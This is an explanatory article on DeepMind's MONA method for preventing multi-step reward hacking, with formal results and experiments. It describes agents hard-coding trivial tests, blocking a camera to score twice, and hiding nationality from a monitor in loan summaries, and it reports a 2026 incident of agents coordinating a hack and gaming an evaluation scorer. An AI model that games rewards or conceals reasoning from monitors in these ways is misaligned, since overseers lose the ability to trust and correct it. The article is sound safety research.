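# Giving step-by-step raters more foresight: AI assistance, search, debate and task decomposition in place of outcome rewards

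## Why rating each step limits what an agent can learn

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent may be a program that plays Go, or a large language model that operates a computer through clicks and typed commands. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

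In many applications, agents are trained with an outcome reward, which depends on what happened after the agent acted, such as whether it won the game, its code passed the tests, or the business made a profit. Outcome rewards are practical because designers only need to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which of many earlier actions helped produce it. Their weakness is that the recorded reward, the number the training system registers, is a stand-in for what the designers care about. When the two differ, training favours actions that raise the recorded reward over those the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

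Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers the case in which nobody notices. Its method rewards each action only according to a rater's judgment of that action, never according to its later results. The rater can be a person, a model, or both. This removes the agent's reason to prepare a hack in advance, but it also means the agent learns only what the rater can recognise as good.

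### Two training objectives

Divide the agent's work into steps, a step being the stretch of behaviour that receives one score. It may be a single click or an hour of work. At step $i$ the agent is in a state $s_i$, which stands for everything relevant about the situation, and chooses an action $a$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

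The term $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for the present step. The sum adds the rewards of all later steps $j$, up to the last step $T$, assuming the agent keeps following $\pi$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over randomness in the policy's choices and in how the environment moves from one state to the next (the transition distribution $\tau$). $\arg\max$ picks the action that makes the whole expression largest. An action with no immediate reward can therefore be chosen because of rewards it makes possible twenty steps later. Most of a trained agent's foresight comes from this sum, so the designers do not have to supply that foresight themselves.

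Myopic optimization deletes the sum. Training reinforces an action only by the reward for that same step, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. Farquhar and colleagues then put foresight back by another route, through the score itself. They call the result Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the instantaneous reward, for what the step achieves immediately. It will often be zero in the middle of a task, as David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, explained in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The non-myopic approval, $r^{A}$, is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without observing the real consequences. In practice a single score may mix the two. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, because a rater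 can give credit for groundwork if they see the point of it when it happens.

Scoring individual steps is not enough by itself to rule out hacks that the rater cannot see. Many developers already score steps and call it process supervision, but Lindner told Filan that the term now usually means rewarding each step while still optimizing the total. An agent trained this way learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, which leaves room for such hacks. MONA differs in that it never credits an action with the scores of later steps.

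### Three plans for a greenhouse

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent runs a greenhouse, and a grower rates each of its steps. The agent's recorded reward goes up when the thermometer shows the right temperature and goes down as the electricity bill rises. The agent has three possible plans, each starting with a different step.

| Plan | Opening step | Unaided rating of that step | Recorded reward in the end | Real worth |
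|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | Run the fans as the manual prescribes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B (good but unfamiliar) | Open the roof before dawn to chill the soil | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| H (prepares a hack) | Carry the thermometer into a cool shed | 3 | 12 | −5 |

Plan B saves a day's worth of cooling, but the grower has never seen anyone do it and doubts it. Under Plan H, the agent switches off the cooling once the thermometer is in the shed. The readings stay perfect and the bill drops to almost nothing, but the plants die.

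Outcome training scores A, B and H at 6, 10 and 12, so it picks H. Training on the grower's unaided approval scores them at 6, 4 and 3, so it picks A. In real worth, A is 11 better than H but 4 worse than B. Whether training on the grower's ratings is better overall therefore depends on how often real tasks contain an option like H and how often they contain one like B. Nobody knows this in general, though Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they judged the downside risks of those systems to be limited.

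### Hacks in one step and in several

Plan H is what Farquhar and colleagues call a multi-step reward hack. In such a hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high total reward, and at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that total but individually insufficient. Here, moving the thermometer gains nothing if the cooling stays on, and if the agent switches the cooling off while the thermometer is still among the plants, the readings climb at once, so that step gains nothing alone either.

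A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that receives a high score by itself. The standard example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe and they rate the answer highly. Another example is writing a program that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. MONA doesn't prevent either, because the undesired action is rewarded in the same step.

The method reduces one problem to another, so it helps only if the remaining problem is easier. Lindner argues that it is, because an agent with ten steps has many more ways to fool a rater than an agent with one. Lindner also argues that over many steps an agent can drift into situations that no human understands, where people rely on the numeric reward because they can no longer follow what is happening. Both arguments seem right, but they depend on the size of a step, which the designers choose. If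 a step lasted a week, the agent could carry out all of Plan H within a single rated step. Lindner's rule of thumb is to use the largest step in which the model cannot cause a catastrophe or set up something irrecoverable. For a research task, that might mean judging whether the approach is sound after an hour of work, instead of judging the result after a day.

Filan had a different worry, that the rater might score the opening step of a hack exactly as highly as an honest step. Myopic training would then favor neither, and the result would depend on which the model happened to try first. Lindner accepted the logic but disputed the premise. He argued that the preparations for a hack usually look odd for the task at hand, so a rater who doesn't suspect a hack will still mark them down a little. In the greenhouse example, this accounts for the gap between 6 and 3. The grower marks the step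 down because she cannot see why a thermometer should go into a shed, even if she suspects nothing about dead plants.

### Why later rewards drop out

The claim that MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack has a formal version, which uses causal influence diagrams from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node represents a decision by the agent, a quantity the agent maximises (a utility node), or some other part of the situation.

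Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. They consider an agent that acts optimally, and give a variable $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while leaving the agent's actual decision in place in every other respect. If this changes the expected utility for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. In other words, influencing $X$ is a means by which the agent gets its score. They prove that a diagram with a single decision $D$ allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if some chain of arrows runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node.

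Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts shift the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to shape those opinions, perhaps by provoking strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. They remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, so changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

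Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* applies the same test to one action $a_i$ in a longer task. (In the diagram, $s_i$ is a state that $a_i$ has already affected.) Under ordinary reinforcement learning every reward from step $i$ onwards is a utility node, and for each later step $j$ there is a chain

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

The agent can therefore have a control incentive on every later state and every later reward. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for $a_i$ are $r_i^{I}$ and $r_i^{A}$, which it reaches only through the chains $a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^{I}$ and $a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^{A}$. The action still affects $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it, but no arrow leads from those later states to the score for step $i$, so the agent cannot raise that score by influencing them.

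In the greenhouse, the afternoon's perfect readings count toward the afternoon's actions, not toward the morning's decision to move the thermometer. The agent still has an incentive to raise $r_i^{A}$ itself. If it could persuade the grower to rate moving the thermometer a 9, it would have every reason to do so, and the theorem doesn't protect against that.

The proof also shows that the result fails if a score depends on a later state. If the grower waits to see the afternoon's readings before she scores the morning's step, she adds an arrow from a later state to the present score, which restores the incentive on that state. This is why Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval must not depend on observed consequences. Methods that help a rater see further also call for caution, because some of them add the same arrow.

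The test covers only the structure of a situation, and Everitt and colleagues note that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram would look the same whether the incentive that MONA leaves in place is weak or overwhelming.

A model may still pursue a hack that its rewards never encouraged, because it may have picked up goals elsewhere in its training.

A short-sighted agent can also succeed in the long run by luck. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that optimizes one step ahead collects the maximum total of 91, while an agent that optimizes two steps ahead ends up with −91. Similarly, the step that looks best now might happen to be the first half of a hack. They consider it highly unlikely that a short-sighted agent would find and exploit a serious hack this way, but that is a judgment about the world that they can't prove.

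### The ceiling

Among the forerunners of their approval signal, Farquhar and colleagues name a 2014 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for what he called approval-directed agents. Christiano imagined a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano was frank about the cost. The quality of such decisions, he wrote, is "limited by the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". An action has to look good to both of them. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are good. This is the approval ceiling. (Christiano hoped to lift it by making the overseer and the agent more capable in parallel.)

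An agent trained on Hugh's approval can still become better than Hugh, which it could not do by only copying him. Hugh's ability to recognise a good action sets the ceiling, and people can often recognise what they could not have produced. Lindner told Filan that he regularly reads a student's research proposal and thinks it a great idea that someone should carry out, but knows he would not have come up with it himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is. Lindner places MONA on a range from pure imitation to full outcome training. How far above imitation it can get depends on how much easier judging is than producing, and this surely varies from task to task.

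Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limit with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. They say the move baffled experts, who thought it was a blunder, but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since no human rater could have foreseen its value. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure. He said Lee Sedol came back to the board and thought hard, and the commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it. A strong amateur would probably have scored it low, but a top professional of 2016 might have scored it well. Lindner accepted that some exceptional moves would stay out of reach but still expected that approval from good players could make an agent significantly superhuman, though neither he nor Filan had run the experiment.

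### Two limit results

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about idealised raters that settle how much of the ceiling comes from the myopic training and how much from the rater. Both assume that training finds the exact maximum of the MONA objective. Here $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, and $s'$ is the state that follows an action.

Theorem C.3 concerns a perfect rater. Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the highest expected total of recorded reward that any policy can collect from state $s$ onwards, and suppose that the approval for action $a$ is exactly $\mathbb{E}[V^{*}(s')]$, the average of that value over the states to which $a$ may lead. The MONA agent then picks the action that maximises

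$$r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V^{*}(s')]$$

This is the expected total for taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. By Bellman's optimality condition, a policy that picks the action with the largest such total in every state is optimal. So the myopic agent can in principle do as well as the best far-sighted one without the sum in its objective, provided that the rater's scores account for the later rewards the sum would have included.

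Theorem C.4 asks less of the rater. Take some expert with policy $\pi$, who need not be optimal, and let $V_{\pi}(s)$ be the expected total if the expert carries on from state $s$. Approval is now $\mathbb{E}[V_{\pi}(s')]$. The MONA agent picks the action with the largest value of

$$Q_{\pi}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{\pi}(s')]$$

which is the total for taking $a$ once and leaving the rest to the expert. The proof then goes as follows.

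1. The expert's own action is among the options. The action that MONA picks therefore has a total at least as large as $V_{\pi}(s)$.
2. This holds in every state. One MONA step followed by the expert does at least as well as the expert alone, wherever the task stands.
3. Now replace the expert's choice at the next step by MONA's choice as well. By point 2, the total cannot fall.
4. Continue to the end of the task. Each replacement leaves the total where it was or raises it, and after the last one MONA makes every decision.

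Hence $V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\geq V_{\pi}(s)$ in every state. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a zero-step improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement. The expert has to know how well she would do from a given position but does not have to think of the best next action herself.

Together, the theorems show that the quality of the approval limits what the agent can learn. They are less reassuring about safety, because every quantity in them is recorded reward. In the greenhouse example, a rater who meets the conditions of Theorem C.3 gives the three opening steps 6, 10 and 12, and training picks the plan that kills the plants. Filan observed more generally that if the approval equals the long-run value of the actual reward function, MONA is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

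### What a helper has to achieve

A helper is anything that informs the grower before she gives her score, such as a simulation, a second model or a panel of experts. For training to pick Plan B, its rating has to rise from 4 to above 6, and Plan H's rating has to stay below Plan B's. If a helper adds 3 points to every rating, Plan A still wins with 9, ahead of Plan B with 7 and Plan H with 6.

Giving a rater better information can make her ratings less safe before it makes them safer. Filan pointed out that a rater is safe if she does not see that a step leads to high reward, or if she sees both the reward and the illegitimate way the agent gets it. She is unsafe if she can tell that the reward will be high but not why. In the greenhouse example, a grower who sees nothing special in the move to the shed rates it 3, one who understands the whole plan rates it −5, and one who learns only that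 the records will look excellent rates it 12. Lindner thought this middle state less likely than either extreme, because the rater would have to predict the future very well yet miss how it comes about, though he conceded that a prediction market could end up there.

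## The MONA experiments and six ways to construct approval

A helper takes time and money, so a rater with one should at least do better than a rater without one. The experiments of Farquhar and colleagues show most clearly what agents learn from unaided ratings. They trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA in three small environments. Two of these, a coding task and a gridworld where the agent can block a camera, provide the baseline. The third is about loan applications.

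### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model Google released in 2024. It reads a short programming problem and, in its first step, writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. In its second step, it writes the program, and the training system runs the program against the agent's own tests. A company might use such a set-up for work it cannot check independently. Farquhar and colleagues could check the programs because every problem also came with ten to twenty good tests that were not used in the reward. They set aside 500 of their 1,149 problems for evaluation.

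Both methods receive the same reward for each step. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, rates the tests. It is instructed to give a test 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 points if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. It is not instructed to check whether the tests cover the problem. The program's score is the fraction of tests it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The rating of the tests has a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

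An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods assign credit differently. Suppose one agent writes ten thorough tests and receives a reward of 0.1 for them. Its 200-character program passes seven, so the second step brings 0.7 minus a length penalty of 0.4, or 0.3. Another agent writes the same trivial test ten times and also receives 0.1. Its 50-character program passes all ten, so the second step brings 1 minus a length penalty of 0.1, or 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the total reward, which is 0.4 for the thorough tests and 1.0 for the trivial ones, so it favors the trivial tests. MONA credits that choice with 0.1 in both cases.

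Farquhar and colleagues ran ten random seeds per method. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with higher recorded reward than MONA but wrote worse programs, as measured by held-out tests. They plot the scores as training curves without stating final figures, but the transcripts illustrate the difference. After 300 to 400 training updates, both agents wrote mostly sound code. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, though, the outcome-trained agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. On a sorting problem at about 500 updates, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function, while the outcome-trained agent wrote ten copies of one test, in which the list was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged.

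Filan's worry about ties applies here, since trivial tests are the shortest to write and MONA seemed to reward them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the automatic rater scored correctness but also had some bias toward more comprehensive tests, and he thought this was probably the main reason. The team never ran a version that scored correctness alone. Lindner considered the rater a fair stand-in for a person.

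The result holds despite this admission. Both methods used the same rater, so its bias cannot explain why only one of them produced the hack. In the invented numbers, a rater that marks repeated tests down by a tenth lowers the reward for the first step from 0.10 to 0.09. That is enough to break a tie under MONA but far too little to offset a gain of 0.6 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a slight penalty from the rater is enough to prevent the hack once later rewards no longer outweigh it. It did not test what happens when the rater gives no penalty at all.

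The experiment provides less evidence about the approval ceiling. Gemini had already received so much training on similar problems that the team prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" so that it would have something to learn. Farquhar and colleagues report that without that prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning still produced the hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. Much of MONA's progress may therefore have come from recovering skills the model already had.

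As expected, MONA also did not prevent the single-step hack, in which agents sometimes wrote a program with a special case for every test input. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary reinforcement learning, though he did not know why, and that the penalty on long programs stopped it.

### Blocking the camera

The gridworld adapts a toy problem that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row toward the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the recorded reward is 1 for every box, minus 0.01 per move, over at most 50 moves. An agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

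Each move counts as a step, and almost none earns an immediate reward, so the foresight has to come from the approval. Farquhar and colleagues simulated the rater. They used a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first, to compute an expert policy that does the task as intended. The approval for a move is the total reward expected if this expert policy took over afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the expert would never push in a second box. Lindner admitted to Filan that this was cheating, since designers who had such an expert could copy it.

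The team added random noise to the approval to imitate a less capable rater. They also varied the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps over which training adds up rewards, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). The resulting agents either failed, did the task, or hacked.

With perfect approval, an agent with a horizon of 1 does the task. As the horizon grows, the agent starts to block the camera, first from the starting positions where this takes the fewest moves and eventually from all of them. With noisy approval, an agent with a horizon of 1 often fails because the ratings mislead it. A somewhat longer horizon helps by letting the agent learn from the real reward a few moves ahead, but a much longer one leads it to block the camera again. Lindner recalled a safe range of about 5 to 15 steps.

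The upper end of that range depends on how many moves lie between blocking the camera and gaining from it, which the quality of the rater hardly changes. The lower end depends on how far the agent must look ahead to make up for the rater's mistakes, so a worse rater raises it and narrows the safe range. If a helper makes the ratings more accurate, designers can get the same competence from a shorter horizon, with more room to spare before hacking begins.

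Farquhar and colleagues also built a version with four semi-translucent boxes, in which the agent needs one, two or three boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it hacked. Designers of a real system would not know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess it cautiously. The team also removed the approval altogether. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval did.

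To test whether MONA worked only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, the team started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera and then trained it with MONA. The network unlearned the hack and did the task as intended. Changing the incentive can therefore remove the hack by itself, at least in this small world.

Lindner told Filan that noise did much less harm than he had expected. He also considered random noise fairly benign, since it rarely favours every move of a subtle hack. Filan pointed out that human mistakes are more systematic. A rater who consistently favoured steps that happen to prepare hacks would be more dangerous, and the experiment doesn't test this case.

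### Looking M steps ahead

The horizon in the gridworld is an instance of what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. If the steps are numbered so that $M=1$ gives MONA, as in their gridworld, the agent looks for

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j))+r^{A}\big(s_{i+M-1},\pi(s_{i+M-1})\big)\Big]$$

The agent optimizes the real rewards of $M$ steps, and the rater's approval stands in for all later rewards. Unlike discounting, this gives the near rewards full weight and excludes the later ones. (The paper's printed formula counts $M$ from zero and places the approval one step later.)

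Training fully excludes rewards beyond the horizon only when $M=1$. If $M=2$, training evaluates the action at step 5 partly by the reward at step 6, which depends on what the agent does there. But training has also shaped the agent's behaviour at step 6, partly through the reward at step 7. The reward at step 7 therefore indirectly influences the action at step 5, although it lies beyond the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues find these effects hard to predict but think they are probably more benign than those of optimizing for the whole task.

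A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more opportunity for hacks, but not always. The decision problem with totals of 91 and −91 is a counterexample. In it, the agent chooses once, at the start, between two paths. The totals are sums of the rewards that Lindner gave Filan from memory.

| Path | Reward at each step | Sum after 1 step | Sum after 2 steps | Sum after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
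| Upper | +1, −10, +100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, +10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

Agents with a horizon of 1 or 3 take the upper path, while an agent with a horizon of 2 takes the lower one. In this example, the first reward alone is a better guide to the total over all three steps than the first two rewards together.

Ruling out such cases requires an assumption about which environments are typical. Lindner said one could assume that an agent acting at random would almost never find a hack. Filan suggested assuming that each reward tends to be similar to the previous one, so a longer horizon is seldom more misleading than a shorter one. Lindner liked the idea, but his team had not found a set of assumptions they were really happy with. The support for a relation between horizon and safety therefore comes from experiments and intuition.

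### Six constructions, from prediction to replay

Both experiments took the rater as given, but anyone who builds a MONA system has to decide where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six options in roughly decreasing order of safety. The options differ in outcome dependence, the degree to which real or simulated consequences determine the score. Assuming perfect optimization, Farquhar and colleagues expect more outcome dependence to bring a higher recorded reward, possibly through hacks, but less safety, because the agent can then gain reward from strategies that people find hard to understand.

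| Construction | Who predicts | Who acts in the continuation | What the rater observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome with the rater's policy | The rater | The rater, in her imagination | No later consequences |
| Predicted value of the action | The rater | The agent, in ways she does not see | No later consequences |
| Stronger predictor | A market, research team or other forecaster | The rater or the agent, as the forecaster assumes | The forecast |
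| Simulated outcome with the rater's policy | Nobody: the continuation is played out | The rater, in a simulator or the real environment | The reward she achieved |
| Simulated outcome with the agent's policy | Nobody: the continuation is played out | The agent, in a simulator | The simulated consequences |
| Full replay | Nobody: the continuation is played out | The agent, in the real environment | The real final reward |

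The invented greenhouse shows what each one does to the opening step of Plan H, the thermometer in the shed.

When the grower predicts how she would finish the day herself, she assumes she would keep the cooling on. The thermometer in the shed would not help her, so she marks the step down. She also marks down Plan B, which is good but unfamiliar, because she would not know what to do with chilled soil. This construction rewards an action only to the extent that it would help the rater do the job. Farquhar and colleagues call it one of the safest options and also the most restrictive.

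If the rater instead predicts the value of the action, she assumes that a capable agent will take the later steps. She can approve of the open roof as soon as she sees why cold soil might save electricity, even if she could not run the greenhouse that way, but she still sees no point in the thermometer. This looser standard depends on actions being easier to judge than to carry out, and the team expect it to be the right choice in many cases. They classify the ratings in their own coding task as this type.

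A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, can reveal benefits of a plan that the grower would miss. But it may also predict that moving the thermometer will produce excellent records without showing her why, and in that case she rates the hack at 12.

When the grower plays out the rest of the day in a simulator, the thermometer is already in the shed. The display shows a pleasant temperature, so she switches off the cooling, which she had kept on when she only imagined the day. She unknowingly completes the hack, and the recorded reward is 12. According to Farquhar and colleagues, constructing approval this way prevents only the hacks that the rater is very unlikely to complete. It gives the agent a reason to set up the others and nudge her toward finishing them, as happened in the loan experiment, where a frozen model took the rater's place.

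By these definitions, the approval in the camera experiment also seems to belong here, since it is the exact return of a simulated expert. The experiment stayed safe because that expert could never be led to push in a second box, but human raters may be less reliable.

If the agent itself finishes the simulated day, it switches off the cooling deliberately. Training then has nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it doesn't reward hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator that calculates the reading from the greenhouse air, wherever the thermometer is, would give no reward for moving the thermometer. Replaying everything in the real environment removes even this protection and makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

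The rater may still look at an action's immediate effect. Rohin Shah, senior author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, discussed an agent booking a restaurant table in the comments on the paper's announcement. An inattentive rater might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". Shah recommended showing the rater the page that appears after each click, which he thought was mostly safe and likely to prevent many such errors. This fits the theorem behind MONA, whose diagram lets approval depend on the state the action directly produces. The agent may also explain its action before the rater scores it. This doesn't restore the incentive to prepare later hacks, but it can make single-step hacks more likely, because a persuasive explanation raises the score immediately.

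Approval can be unsafe even when the rater observes no consequences, as a case from Filan shows. Suppose the agent sets up a computer program or a company and gives it a goal. The rater approves because she correctly expects the goal to be met, though she cannot tell how. Her score then depends on the outcome almost as much as if she had observed it. Lindner agreed that the outcome reward enters the approval in this case, and said his team had no general way to prevent it.

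Lindner also saw an advantage in simulated outcomes over real ones. Filan had imagined an AI that makes a chemical which leaves its rater woozy and pleased. A rater who watches a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving of it has reason to be suspicious, but once she has actually taken it, she may no longer care. A simulator therefore lets the rater see the consequences with her judgment intact, which an outcome reward does not guarantee.

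The order of the list is still an expectation. Farquhar and colleagues left later work to map the options in a realistic setting and find the best balance between safety and creativity. Lindner told Filan that realistic demonstrations were the main thing his team had hoped for but not achieved. The agents available when they began did not explore sensible strategies in the more complex environments, so reinforcement learning of any kind had few such strategies to reinforce. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. No test on realistic agent tasks appears to have followed by October 2026, though a 2026 reproduction tests learned raters.

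### When designers should use it

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of current systems to improve monitoring before turning to MONA, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected this to change as systems became more capable, especially once models seemed able to copy themselves.

Monitoring has a weakness if its verdicts become part of the reward. The MONA paper describes an agent trained to make money that discovers it can extort people with malicious software. If a scanner catches the software and developers train the agent against that scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to disguise the code instead of giving up the scheme. Under MONA, disguising the code brings no advantage unless it makes the step look better to the rater. The paper compares a weak monitor to a weak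 antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. It therefore makes an exception even for current systems, whose developers may need MONA if they cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes it hard to maintain the premise that stakes are low. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how agents built by OpenAI coordinated the hack over several days. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, under the same title, counts about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and reports long joint efforts to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheating. Agents can evidently pursue a high score through many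 connected steps and harm outsiders on the way. The incident does not show that outcome rewards taught them to do so, or that MONA would have prevented it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer, among other questions, whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

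## Rating a step by playing it forward

A rater who doubts whether a step will help can have someone continue from it, which is called a rollout, and see how the task ends. If it ends well, she can credit a step whose point she had missed. The grower needs this kind of help with Plan B. Farquhar and colleagues tried a rollout in their loan-application environment, and it brought back the reward hack that MONA had removed.

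### Loan decisions and a forbidden fact

The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, handles applications for a $5,000 loan in two steps. It first reads an application and summarises the factors that matter for the decision. It then sees only this summary and answers "accept" or "reject". The designers want it to ignore the applicant's nationality. After the first step, a monitor, which is a frozen copy of Flash, rates from 0 to 10 how far the summary discusses or alludes to nationality, and the agent loses 1 point for a rating of 10. After the second step, the agent gains 1 point if its decision matches the label in the data and loses 1 if it does not.

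The team built the data so that nationality would be tempting. They drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random, and set expenses by adding random noise to income. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that goes by cash flow alone can expect at most

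$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

points per decision, while one that knows the nationality can reach 1. An average well above 0.4 is a sign that nationality has got through to the second step.

With five random seeds per method, ordinary reinforcement learning climbed above 0.4 and MONA settled at about 0.4. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 for both. To check whether nationality caused the decisions, the team changed only the nationality in each application and kept everything else, including the label. The outcome-trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The outcome-trained agent's summaries had carried the forbidden information in a form that the monitor missed but the agent's second step could use. Ordinary training rewarded such summaries for the decisions they led to. MONA rewarded a summary only according to the monitor's score, which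 was practically the same for every summary that didn't mention nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues present this as a model of agents that learn to hide their reasoning from a monitor, but a mistake in one experiment complicates that reading. They accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned points for discussing nationality. The outcome-trained agent still kept nationality out of the open text and passed it on covertly. The team suspect that Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The penalty therefore did not make the agent hide the information, though the contrast between the two training methods still holds.

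### A frozen model finishes the task

In the runs above, MONA's approval for the summary came from a model that looked only for mentions of nationality. The team also tried approval from a rollout, in which a frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training remained myopic. When the team again changed only the nationality, they found that the agent's decisions depended on it.

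Freezing the continuation model prevents it and the agent from developing a shared code during training, because the frozen model learns nothing. But the frozen model still reacts to what it reads, regularly enough for training to exploit. In a hypothetical case, a neutral summary leads it to match the label 70% of the time, so the summary gets an approval of 0.4. Another summary tilts it toward accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones, which raises the match rate to 85%. That summary gets 0.7, and training reinforces it. The agent gains by steering the model that finishes the task, even if that model does not detect the hack.

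The causal diagram shows the same thing. If $d$ is the frozen model's decision and $r$ the reward for it, the rollout creates the chain

$$a_1 \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow d \rightarrow r \rightarrow r_1^{A}$$

which gives the agent a control incentive on $d$. In effect, the rollout has turned a two-step hack into a single-step one, because the summary now earns its high score by itself. MONA offers no protection against single-step hacks.

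Rollouts are appealing as an aid to competence for the same reason. The average of many rollouts by a frozen model estimates the approval that Theorem C.4 assumes, with the frozen model as the imperfect expert. The agent should therefore collect at least as much recorded reward as the frozen model would. In the loan task, recorded reward includes the 0.6 points that can be earned only by using nationality.

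Designers could periodically replace the frozen model with the improved agent to keep the ratings up to date, but this would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning done in stages. In the idealised setting of the theorem, repeating the replacement is a standard algorithm called policy iteration, which ends at the policy that is optimal for the whole task.

The loan experiment could show the danger of rollouts but hardly their benefit, because MONA with the plain monitor already scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

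### How much of the hack needed cooperation

If a frozen reader can be steered this easily, the original hack under ordinary training may not have needed two cooperating steps at all. Farquhar and colleagues examined this by giving the trained agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and letting it decide. They compared its reward with the reward the agent got by deciding for itself:

$$\text{learned decision advantage}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

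A value near zero means that the frozen model does about as well with the summaries as the agent that wrote them.

Early in ordinary training the advantage was low. The agent had found summaries that pushed an untrained reader toward the rewarded decision, so its hack required little coordination. Later the advantage rose to roughly the MONA agent's level. By then the agent's second step had got better at recovering nationality from the summaries, and the frozen reader did worse with them.

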